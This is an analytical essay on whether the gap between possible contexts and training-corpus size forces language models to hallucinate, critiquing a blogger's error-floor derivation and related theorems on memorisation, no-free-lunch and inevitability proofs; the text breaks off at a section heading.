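# Does data sparsity force language models to hallucinate?

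## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of existing text. Such programs sometimes produce statements that sound right but are false, a fault commonly called hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research that cited invented cases.

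Researchers have proposed many causes, among them errors in the training text and text that has gone out of date. One explanation rests on quantity alone. It concerns the context, meaning the text a model has before it when it predicts or answers, and it runs in four steps:

1. Possible contexts vastly outnumber the examples in any training corpus.
2. So some contexts have little support, that is, little training evidence from identical or similar contexts.
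3. Where support is thin, the model cannot reliably pick the right output.
4. So the hallucination rate, averaged over contexts, is above zero.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies a version of this argument to facts instead of contexts. It says that the number of facts about the world keeps growing, while a corpus holds a finite set of them from one point in time, and that a model is likely to hallucinate where facts are missing from the corpus.

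Step 1 is arithmetic. Step 3 is much more open to doubt, because a context can be new without being hard. For example, a model that has learned to add can complete a sum that nobody has ever written down, but no skill would let it work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Step 3 also depends on the model giving a definite answer, and the average in step 4 is taken over an unspecified set of contexts.

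### How a language model writes

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the list of all tokens it can read or write. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), a paper on a tokenizer for Indian languages, reports vocabulary sizes of 131,072 entries for Mistral's Tekken, 151,669 for Qwen3 and 200,019 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The round figure of 100,000 is therefore cautious.

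Given a context, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 0.87, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.51. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, so a next-token predictor is also a probability distribution over all texts, as Kalai and Vempala point out.

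Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the corpus. It doesn't mark sentences as true or false, and provides only examples of fluent language. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucination to this. The model that pretraining produces is called a base model.

Developers then train the base model further on how to respond. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this training for the largest. The model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. One of the five task areas combines following instructions with abstention, which means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to assert anything.

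A base model seldom abstains, because it imitates text whose writers seldom begin a statement and then break off to admit ignorance. Later training can make a model abstain much more often. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

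### Counting contexts

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, 2000) worked out the count behind step 1 for words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences, and a model that treated each sequence separately would need about that many parameters. The same arithmetic applies to tokens, but current models can take far more than ten. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) presents two models that accept a million tokens. For such models, the number of contexts in the context space, the set of all possible contexts up to a given length, has millions of digits.

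Pretraining corpora contain on the order of 10¹³ tokens. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models share a corpus of 22 trillion, and DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion. A corpus contains at most one ten-token sequence for each starting position, so 10¹³ tokens can cover no more than one in 10³⁷ of the sequences possible with a vocabulary of 100,000. The four K2-Horizon models use a vocabulary of 250,624, which allows about 10⁵⁴ ten-token sequences, and their corpus contains at most about two in every 10⁴¹ of them.

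Collecting more text does little to close this kind of gap. Each additional token of context multiplies the number of possible sequences by 100,000, so the corpus would have to grow by the same factor to cover the same share of them. A large corpus has more tokens than the 10¹⁰ possible pairs but fewer than the 10¹⁵ possible triples, so it can't cover even every three-token sequence.

Token counts are a rough measure of corpus size. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with strong Korean coverage, trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other tokenizers compared in the paper, because the model's own tokenizer fits more text into each token. About 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon pretraining tokens are synthetic, which means software generated them, partly by rewriting existing text. A rewritten passage adds tokens and new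 contexts but not necessarily new facts, which matters for an argument about how much information a model has to learn from.

A more serious weakness of the count is that nearly all of the 10⁵⁰ sequences are gibberish that nobody will ever type. The journal version of *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) makes the relevant observation about ordinary text, that a word sequence used to test a model is likely to differ from every sequence in its training data. The paper proposes a remedy, which is to have the model learn which words resemble one another, so that a training sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also raises the probability of one about a dog running in a room. The training data may therefore still provide plenty of evidence about a context that never appears in it.

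### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai and Vempala note that there is no clear agreement on what counts as a hallucination. At least three definitions appear in this debate, and a result proved for one does not automatically hold for another.

The narrowest definition of hallucination applies to single tokens. It assumes that every context has exactly one correct next token, and defines the hallucination probability as the total probability the model gives to all other tokens, 1 − P(correct token | context). This definition is mathematically convenient, and the attempt to derive a minimum hallucination rate from the number of contexts relies on it, but it fits language badly. After the words "had a tuna", both "sandwich" and "salad" are reasonable, and a model that gave each a probability of one half would have a hallucination rate of at least 50% without having asserted anything false.

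A hallucination, in the ordinary sense, is a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, and a version of the work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Plausibility is essential to the definition. Hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models, an old kind that predicts each word from the two before it, because they produced mostly gibberish.

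It is not always clear which errors count as hallucinations. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, and Kalai and colleagues class this as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala had earlier observed that such mistakes, where a rule determines the answer, are often called reasoning errors instead.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use a looser version of this definition in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They assume a set of acceptable outputs for each input and call anything outside the set a hallucination. Several answers can then be right at once, which removes the tuna problem. But an output no longer has to be false to be a hallucination. Even a blank reply counts as one if the set does not include it, and whether "I don't know" counts depends on how one draws up the set.

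The third definition does not depend on whether a statement is true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, treat the training corpus as a sample from some source, such as Wikipedia, which can be described as a probability distribution over statements. Every statement with a positive probability in the source is a fact, and every other statement is a hallucination. An error that Wikipedia contains therefore counts as a fact, while a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. A model can produce a statement that is missing from its training data without hallucinating, provided the statement has a positive probability in the source.

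If the source contains nothing false, every false statement is absent from it, but an absent statement can still be true. A proof that a model must often produce statements absent from the source therefore shows that it must often produce false ones only if true but absent statements are rare. That assumption is fair for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where there are endless true statements that nobody has written.

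### Above zero, large, or unavoidable

The conclusion of the four steps, that the average rate is above zero, is weak, since a rate of one false answer in a trillion would satisfy it. Softmax gives every token some probability because an exponential is never zero. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string has some probability too, including false ones. Kalai and Vempala note that a model that gives every string a positive probability must hallucinate with positive probability, but that hallucinations will be rare if that probability is small. This argument doesn't depend on sparse data and would hold even for a model with an unlimited corpus. An operator can also avoid this result by setting the program always to take the highest-scoring token, so that low-scoring strings never appear.

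The claim that the hallucination rate is large enough to matter is a separate one, and it requires a number and a stated distribution of contexts. Most possible strings are nonsense, so an average over all of them is a poor measure of the rate on questions people ask a model. Kalai and Vempala derive a lower bound that can be large, but only for facts that cannot be inferred from other facts.

Some writers go further and claim that no system can avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample: a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate. The program is of limited use, but it refutes a claim about all systems. Kalai and Vempala, whose title could be read as making this claim, also warn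 against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

The best-known proofs that hallucination is inevitable, by Xu and colleagues (2024) and Banerjee and colleagues (2024), use results from the theory of computation and don't depend on the size of the corpus. In outline, the method is to list all possible programs and construct a set of right answers that each program fails to match on at least one input. As Suzuki and colleagues state the theorem, every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design and training data.

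Suzuki and colleagues accept the infinite-inputs theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, if a random positive integer i is drawn with probability (1/2)ⁱ, the chance of drawing one above 20 is about one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such integers. They prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily low, although the amount needed may be enormous. Their reply to the theorem is convincing, but it doesn't answer the sparsity argument, which is that there isn't enough data.

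The remaining dispute is therefore about how high the rate is for a given kind of question and system. Some of the evidence comes from theorems that set a lower or upper bound on the rate, each under its own assumptions about how much can be learned about one context from another. Measurements of real text show how much of it is new relative to a corpus and how well models predict the new parts. Researchers have also trained models on invented facts, controlling how often each fact appears, so that they can compare the error rate with the theory. Tests of deployed models come closest to actual use, but in these tests the effects of the corpus, later training, abstention and access to outside sources are hard to separate.

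## Deriving a floor from the number of contexts

In May 2025 a blogger published a derivation that turns the four steps of the sparsity argument into a formula. The formula gives a floor, a value that the average hallucination rate cannot fall below, based on corpus size, context length and temperature. The blogger offers it as an illustrative model and does not test it on data. Unlike the informal argument, the derivation states its assumptions, so a reader can check each one. It uses the single-token definition of hallucination, in which each context has one correct next token.

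### From training examples to an error rate

The derivation treats the corpus as a list of examples, each of which pairs a context with the token that came next. The number of examples, |D|, is roughly the corpus size in tokens. A similarity function, or kernel, K(X, Xⱼ), gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much training context Xⱼ bears on the current context X. The evidence for a token y is the sum of these similarities over the examples in which y came next:

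E(y) = Σⱼ K(X, Xⱼ), over examples j whose next token was y

An example with an identical context adds 1 to the evidence, and an unrelated one adds nothing. The total evidence E_X is the sum of E(y) over the whole vocabulary. The blogger then assumes that the model gives token y the score

s(y) = β·E(y) − β′·E_X + c

Here β sets how strongly evidence raises a score, β′ sets a penalty for contexts with a lot of evidence overall, and c is a constant.

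Softmax turns a difference between two scores into a ratio of probabilities. To keep the error in a context at or below some level ε, the correct token needs a probability of at least 1 − ε, which leaves its strongest rival with at most ε. The ratio between them must therefore be at least (1 − ε)/ε, and the correct token must lead its rival in evidence by at least

M = T·L/β, where L = log((1 − ε)/ε)

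The logarithm is natural. With β and T both set to 1, an error of 5% requires a lead of 2.9, or about three more identical training examples than the rival has, and an error of 1% requires a lead of 4.6.

If the total evidence in a context is below M, no token can lead by M, and the error there is above ε. To find how common such contexts are, the blogger counts all Nⁿ possible contexts of n tokens equally, where N is the vocabulary size. Suppose the similarities between an average training example and all possible contexts add up to S. A corpus of |D| examples then supplies |D|·S units of evidence, or a mean of |D|·S/Nⁿ per context.

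Markov's inequality converts this mean into a share. For a quantity that is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches some value a is at most its mean divided by a. If contexts have 0.5 units of evidence on average and the margin is 2.9, at most 17% of them can reach the margin. In general the share of contexts below the margin is at least 1 − k/L, where

k = C·|D| / (Nⁿ·T), with C = β·S

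The error exceeds ε in each of those contexts, so the average error over all contexts is at least

ε·(1 − k/L)

This holds for any ε below one half, so one can choose the ε that gives the highest floor. A small ε makes the first factor small, while an ε close to one half makes L small, which shrinks the second factor. The floor is highest when L² = k·(L + 1 + e^−L), which has no simple solution but is easy to solve numerically.

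| k | Best ε | Minimum share of contexts with error above ε | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.000018 | 0.084 | 0.0000015 |

For small k, the floor is roughly ½ − √(k/2), which approaches one half as k approaches 0. For large k, the best L is close to k + 1 and the floor is about e^−(k+1)/(k+1). The blogger rounds L to k and gets e^−k/k, which is too high by a factor that approaches e (about 2.7) as k grows. Either way, the floor falls exponentially once data are plentiful.

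The blogger doesn't estimate C, so calculating a floor for a real model requires further assumptions. The simplest assumption is that only identical contexts count, which makes S equal to 1. With ten-token contexts, a vocabulary of 100,000, 10¹³ training examples, and β and T equal to 1, k is 10⁻³⁷ and the floor is almost exactly one half.

### Checking the steps

The penalty term in the score has no effect. It is the same for every token in a given context, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor and cancels. The only competition in the model comes from softmax, although the blogger describes the penalty as making a token compete with the background evidence for all tokens. The mistake is harmless, since β′ does not appear in the final bound.

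The scoring rule implies that the error exceeds ε whenever total evidence is below M, which the post introduces as a simplifying assumption. Evidence is never negative, so the correct token's lead over a rival can't exceed its own evidence, which can't exceed the total.

The limit of one half is much too low, even under the model's own assumptions. A model with no evidence gives every token the same score, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 it picks the correct one once in 100,000 tries, an error rate of 99.999%. The 50% figure comes from comparing the correct token with only one other token. The blogger explains it as random guessing between "correct" and "incorrect", but a model guessing at random chooses among tokens, nearly all of which are wrong.

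This is easy to repair by counting the probability that all N − 1 wrong tokens keep even when they have no evidence. The correct token then needs evidence of at least (T/β)·(L + log(N − 1)). For a vocabulary of 100,000, the extra term is 11.5. Using this larger requirement in the same argument, and allowing ε above one half, raises the floors in the table to about 0.99, 0.85 and 0.066. The floor still collapses as data accumulate, but this takes more data. If one accepts the scoring rule and the way of averaging, the argument therefore proves a higher floor than originally claimed.

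### The basis for the scoring rule

The blogger adds up similarities because of a result about very wide neural networks. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that a network's training follows a kernel, a measure of similarity between examples computed from how each one would change the network's parameters. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this kernel stays fixed during training, and the trained network's output for a new input depends on the input's similarity to the training examples under that kernel.

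The exact formula differs from the blogger's sum. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write the fully trained network's prediction as

f(x) = (K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ)) · H⁻¹ · y

where y lists the target values of the n training examples and H is the table of similarities among the examples themselves. The inverse of H corrects for overlap. If two examples are nearly the same, the formula does not count their evidence twice, and at a training example the prediction equals the target. A plain sum has no such correction, so a passage that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that appears once. The requirement of "three more identical examples" comes from the plain sum and not from the theory of wide networks. That theory also covers a different kind of training here, since Arora and colleagues assume a squared-error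 objective and language models normally maximise the probability of the next token.

Language models also probably don't behave like infinitely wide networks. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a network in that limit doesn't learn features, because its internal representations stay close to their random starting values. Language models depend on learned representations to recognise that two contexts are alike. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) studied a simplified form of attention, the operation most language models use to relate tokens to one another. They calculated that a network would need a width above 10²⁴ for one standard set of images and above 10²⁹ for another before the fixed kernel described it well. Both widths are at least 12 orders of magnitude beyond any known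 network. The calculation doesn't settle the matter for text, because it used images and simplified attention, but it doesn't support the blogger's starting point.

Under the scoring rule, scores rise in proportion to evidence, so the odds in favour of the correct token rise exponentially, and doubling its lead squares the odds. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found much slower improvement. The study asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50. An automated system checked 8,913 references against bibliographic databases and scored each for accuracy. For the 16 models in the main analysis, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of topic size and of model size, so each doubling of the literature on a topic multiplies the odds by the same factor. Near the middle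 of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08 to the accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1.

The comparison is loose. The number of works on a topic only roughly measures training evidence, partly because a larger literature also contains more facts to remember, and the fitted curve explains only 60% of the variation. But if odds grow as a power of the evidence rather than exponentially, the floor at high k should fall far more slowly than e^−k. The exponential decline comes from the assumed scoring rule, so it is not a sound basis for predicting what more data would do.

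### Temperature

The bound depends on temperature T through k, which is inversely proportional to T. If k is 1 at a temperature of 1, the floor is 0.064. Halving the temperature lowers the floor to 0.016, and doubling it raises the floor to 0.14. The floor approaches zero as T approaches zero, however small the corpus is.

A model set to zero temperature can still make errors. In a context without any evidence, every token has the same score, so lowering the temperature doesn't separate them. In a context where a wrong token has the most evidence, lowering the temperature makes the error more likely, until at zero the model always makes it. The floor doesn't account for either case because it depends only on the average amount of evidence, which could be the same if the correct token had a small lead in every context, enough to prevent errors at zero temperature.

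The same model that produces the floor also implies that lowering the temperature helps where the correct token is already the most likely and hurts where another token is more likely. Experiments show both effects. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, collected 1,000 questions per model and dataset that the model answered correctly at zero temperature, then asked each question ten times at every setting from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily for all five models, and some of the smaller ones lost more than 60% of their accuracy. The questions were chosen so that the right answer was already the most likely, so added randomness could only lower accuracy.

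Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested the opposite situation. The test included questions about people or details that did not appear in the documents the model had been given, so any specific answer was an invention. At zero temperature and with 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5 invented an answer to fewer than 2% of these questions and DeepSeek V3 to nearly 29%. Most of the 35 models invented answers less often at higher temperatures, possibly because a little randomness sometimes produces a refusal when an invention is the most likely output. Zero temperature still gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases.

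These questions test whether a model uses the documents it is given, not what it learned from its corpus. The references that Smith and colleagues collected are closer to the blogger's subject, since the models had to recall them. The models in the main analysis ran at zero temperature, and many still invented references. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination in industrial uses, explains that lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent but can't supply an association the model lacks or correct a wrong one.

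### Averaging over strings that nobody types

The most serious problem with the floor is that the average gives equal weight to all possible strings, including gibberish. A random string of ten tokens has no correct next token, and a model that continues it badly harms nobody.

An invented case shows how misleading such an average can be. Suppose that people only ever type a billion different contexts, all equally often, and that a corpus of 10¹³ examples contains 10,000 examples of each. If the examples for each context agree on the next token, the blogger's model makes practically no errors for anyone who uses it. With ten-token contexts and identical matching, however, k is still 10⁻³⁷, and the average error over all possible strings is still at least one half, because nearly all of those strings are ones that nobody types.

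The derivation works equally well with a different average. Let contexts have whatever probabilities they have in actual use, and let r be the average similarity between a context drawn in this way and a training example picked at random. The mean evidence is then |D|·r, and the same steps lead to the same bound with

k = β·|D|·r / T

The number of possible contexts has disappeared from the formula. It mattered only because uniform averaging made r tiny.

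Suzuki and colleagues cite a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, to argue that very improbable inputs can be ignored. The theorem concerns long sequences of independent draws from a source. If the source has an entropy of H bits, a measure of how unpredictable each draw is, nearly all the probability falls on about 2^(mH) of the possible sequences of length m. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token sequences, and the entropy would be 16.6 bits per token if every token were equally likely. If real text had 5 bits per token, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 10¹⁵ of those sequences would matter in practice. This is only a rough guide to the reduction, because tokens in a text are not independent.

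The reduction is large, but 10¹⁵ is still a hundred times the number of examples in a corpus of 10¹³ tokens, and longer contexts widen the gap again. Weighting contexts by use therefore invalidates the calculation that puts the floor at one half, but it doesn't show that models have seen most of what people will ask.

Weighting by use also exposes a weakness in Markov's inequality. Suppose half of all use involves stock phrases with a million examples each, and the other half involves contexts with none. The mean evidence is 500,000, so k is huge and the floor is zero, yet the model is guessing half the time. A better form of the bound leaves out the mean altogether:

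average error > ε × (share of use in which total evidence is below M)

This version holds for any distribution in which some contexts fall below the margin, even when the evidence is uneven. But someone has to measure the share, because counting possible strings doesn't reveal it.

### How far one example reaches

The other quantity hidden in the formula is the reach of a single training example. The blogger folds it into the constant C and then discusses what happens as contexts get longer and Nⁿ grows. But S, the total similarity that one example spreads over all contexts, need not stay constant as the number of contexts grows. Under the original uniform average, it is clearer to write

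k = β·|D|·w / T, where w = S/Nⁿ

Here w is the share of context space that one example informs. If longer contexts contain more irrelevant material, an example can inform the same share of a much larger space, in which case k does not change.

Suppose the similarity function depends only on the last two tokens of a context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10¹⁰ possible pairs, so w is 10⁻¹⁰. A corpus of 10¹³ examples has about 1,000 for each pair, and k is 1,000 if β and T are 1. The floor is then below 10⁻⁴³⁷, regardless of the length of the full context.

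If the last three tokens must match instead of the last two, the 10¹⁵ possible triples have an average of k = 0.01 examples each. The floor then rises from almost zero to 0.43, close to its maximum. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the width of the kernel, which the derivation doesn't specify.

A wide kernel doesn't make a good model, though. The two-token rule is essentially the trigram model, which writes mostly gibberish even though its floor is nearly zero. It has plenty of evidence, but that evidence often favours the wrong token. When a sentence about a particular person reaches "born in", there may be thousands of examples with the same last two words, but hardly any are relevant to that person, so the correct answer has no lead over the alternatives.

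Measurements suggest that models usually need more than a few tokens but far less than the whole context. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took passages of up to 7,000 tokens for which one of three models confidently predicted the actual next token, then looked for the shortest ending of each passage that gave the same confident prediction on its own. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. The shortest ending tested had 32 tokens, so the study can't show how often two or three would be enough. It also leaves out the predictions the models got wrong, which may be the ones that most need distant information.

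Ignoring distant tokens is not enough to produce a high k. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible sequences of 32 tokens, so a rule that required all 32 to match would leave the floor at one half. An example must also inform contexts that are worded differently. The learned word similarities of Bengio and colleagues make this happen, and each word that has substitutes multiplies the number of sentences that one example informs.

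Similarity of this kind cannot easily lower the floor much if the average is uniform over all possible contexts. For ten-token contexts, one example would have to inform 10³⁷ others to bring k up to 1, which requires about 5,000 acceptable substitutes for every token. Most of those 10³⁷ sequences would be nonsense. The requirement is much lower if contexts are weighted by use. If, for illustration, 10¹⁵ ten-token contexts are in use and equally common, and β and T stay at 1, one example needs to inform only 100 of them to bring k to 1. This is possible if two of its tokens have ten substitutes each. If it informs 1,000, k is 10 and the blogger's floor is 0.0000015. A corpus much smaller than the set of contexts in use is therefore compatible with a very low floor, although these numbers don't estimate a real model's error.

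### What remains of the argument

The derivation proves that if a model scores tokens by adding up evidence in the assumed way, its error must exceed ε wherever the total evidence is too small. If such contexts make up a known share of some distribution, the average error over that distribution has a known lower bound. The result does not require these contexts to be typical of use, or the correct tokens to be facts.

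That implies a high rate of false answers only if an average training example is relevant to very little of what people ask. The ratio of possible contexts to corpus size is not evidence for this, because it can be very large both for a model that generalises well and for one that only repeats memorised passages.

Das and Srivastava also use a Markov-style argument. They assume that true statements are rare and that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. In the blogger's derivation, the kernel determines whether the data favor some unseen statements over others. For a model that produces unseen statements at a given rate, Das and Srivastava's bound does not weaken as the corpus grows.

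## How much data is needed when no context informs another

The sparsity argument is strongest when the kernel has zero width, so that a training example informs only its own context. One can then calculate the lowest possible error exactly, without any assumptions about scores or softmax.

### An exact calculation

Suppose there are C equally likely questions, each with one correct answer out of R possibilities. A random draw fixes each answer independently, so one answer gives no clue to another. Birthdays are roughly like this, and Kalai and colleagues use them as their example of arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn. The training set consists of N examples, each a random question with its correct answer. The model must then answer a new random question.

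A single training example misses this question with probability 1 − 1/C, and all N examples miss it with probability (1 − 1/C)^N. If the training set contains the question, a model that has memorised its examples answers correctly. If it doesn't, any guess fails with probability 1 − 1/R. The expected error is therefore

(1 − 1/C)^N · (1 − 1/R)

which is close to e^(−N/C) when C and R are large. No training method can do better, because nothing in the data favours one answer to an unseen question over another.

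| N/C | Questions missing from the training set | Error with 2 possible answers | Error with 365 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 45.2% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 18.4% | 36.7% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.34% | 0.67% |

For a given R, the error depends only on N/C, the number of examples per question. With as many examples as questions, 37% of the questions are missing from the data because random draws repeat others. With many possible answers, reducing the error to 1% requires about 4.6 examples per question, and each further tenfold reduction requires another 2.3.

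For the ten-token contexts counted earlier, C is 10⁵⁰, and a corpus of 10¹³ examples leaves the error at 99.999%, the same as blind guessing. Models predict ordinary text far better than that, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for language. Real contexts are not equally likely, and their continuations are not independent.

A model needs much more data when no context informs another. For example, there are a million ways to add two whole numbers below 1,000. If each answer were arbitrary, a model trained on 10,000 random examples would get about 99% of the million wrong, whereas a model that learned to add from the same examples would get them all right.

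### Averaging over all possible truths

The calculation is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, one of a family of results from the 1990s associated mainly with David Wolpert. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. After someone has tried six kinds, there are four possible combinations of tasty and not tasty for the other two. Whatever a learning method predicts, it is right about both kinds in one combination, right about one kind in two combinations, and wrong about both in the fourth.

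On average over the four truths, every method is wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that this happens in general because every truth on which a method does well has an inverse on which it does badly.

The toy case involves the same average, because choosing each answer independently at random makes every possible set of answers equally likely. The error of 1 − 1/R on unseen questions is therefore the no-free-lunch result for R possible answers, and (1 − 1/C)^N is the share of questions that are unseen.

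Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the average presupposes this conclusion, because if all possible truths are equally likely, past data have no bearing on a new case and learning is impossible. Wolpert defended the average by arguing that a different weighting of truths could just as well favour one algorithm as another. But this defence takes a uniform average over weightings instead of over truths, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that anyone who relies on such an average has to justify it. Using the toy case as a model of language requires the same justification.

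*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that how well a method generalises depends on how closely it is aligned with the truths that are actually probable given the training data.

Under a weaker theorem, which does not weight all truths equally, every method that works from data alone does badly on some truth where another method does well. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a result of this kind, using the uniform average over truths as an intermediate step. Suppose that answers are yes or no, that all inputs are equally likely and that the training set covers at most half of them. Averaged over all truths, the method is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least one quarter, and its error on at least one truth must be at least that high.

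A small corpus therefore can't guarantee a low error. But nothing in the theorem suggests that the real facts are among the bad cases for a real model. Without a reason to think they are, we can't conclude from sparsity that the model must hallucinate.

### How much data would always be enough

Suzuki and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and look for an amount of data that suffices whatever the truth is. They define the hallucination probability of a model h as

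HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S))

where S is a random input and F₀(S) is its set of acceptable outputs. This is the error of the toy case, except that inputs can have any length, their probabilities can differ, and a question can have several right answers.

The proof uses a deliberately trivial algorithm, the Rote Memorizer. It stores every training input with its output, returns the stored output when that input recurs, and otherwise returns an empty string. The proof assumes that training inputs come from the same distribution as later ones and that every training output is acceptable.

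There are infinitely many possible inputs, but choosing a large enough length n makes the total probability of inputs longer than n as small as desired. Only finitely many inputs remain, so a large enough random training set is very likely to contain all of them except some whose total probability is tiny. The memoriser then fails only on long or very rare inputs, and enough training data makes the probability of either as small as desired.

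A sufficient number of examples is

m = (A/q) · ln(A/(2q)), with A = |Σ|^(n+1)

Here |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet and q is the probability that an input is longer than n symbols. With this many examples, the hallucination probability is below 2q, except for unlucky training sets whose total probability is at most 2q.

Suppose an alphabet has two letters and 2% of inputs are longer than three letters. There are 15 strings of up to three letters, counting the empty one. A is 16, so 4,794 examples are enough for a hallucination probability below 4%, with 96% confidence. If the limit is four letters and q stays at 2%, the number rises to 10,696. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a limit of ten tokens, it is about 6.5 × 10⁵⁸.

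These figures are higher than some cases require. If the 15 strings were the only inputs and equally likely, 47 examples would bring the expected error below 4%, by the toy formula. The larger figure has to hold for every possible distribution, including those in which several strings are rare, and for nearly every training set rather than just on average.

No algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. In an appendix, Suzuki and colleagues assume that only the typical length of inputs is known in advance. Then, for any algorithm given too few examples, some distribution of inputs and set of right answers make the expected hallucination probability at least one half. Too few means fewer than roughly the number of possible short strings, which is 15 in the two-letter example.

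The proof supports only half that number, because the no-free-lunch theorem it uses requires at least twice as many inputs as examples. The toy formula shows that this factor of two matters. With 15 examples of 15 equally likely strings, the memoriser's expected error is about 36%, not 50%. The halved number still grows exponentially.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that any proof of success with a realistic corpus must assume something about the structure of language, and that an algorithm that doesn't use this structure will perform no better than the memoriser. They don't conclude that language models need 10⁵⁸ examples, since such huge numbers describe how much data is needed when the structure is ignored.

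Their guarantee also fails if people ask about things that the source of the training data never covers. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) argues from such cases that hallucination is inevitable, because the future may differ from the past, new tasks appear, and no finite experience guarantees correct generalisation. The premise is reasonable. In the toy case, if half of all questions come from outside the source, the error on that half stays at 1 − 1/R however large N becomes. But the absence of a guarantee only makes errors possible, and doesn't make them certain or fix their rate.

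### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved the infinite-inputs theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The theorem is compatible with the memoriser's guarantee because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. The proof lists the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and lists all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It defines the right answer to input sᵢ as a string that none of the models from h₀ to hᵢ gives. A successful memoriser at position k in the list is therefore wrong on every input from sₖ onward, but it can be right on the earlier inputs, which can have almost all the probability.

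Model hₖ therefore gets sₖ and every later input wrong, but it may get all k inputs before sₖ right. If k is large enough, the later inputs together have almost no probability. A memoriser that has stored the answers to the first k inputs must be at position k or later, since every earlier model gets at least one of them wrong.

Every model on the list makes some errors, but the error rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reveals little about probabilities.

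Bowen Xu instead objects that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many inputs and a training set could in theory contain them all. This refutes the claim about infinitely many errors but not the sparsity argument, because even ten-token inputs far outnumber the examples in any corpus.

### What assumptions about the facts make possible

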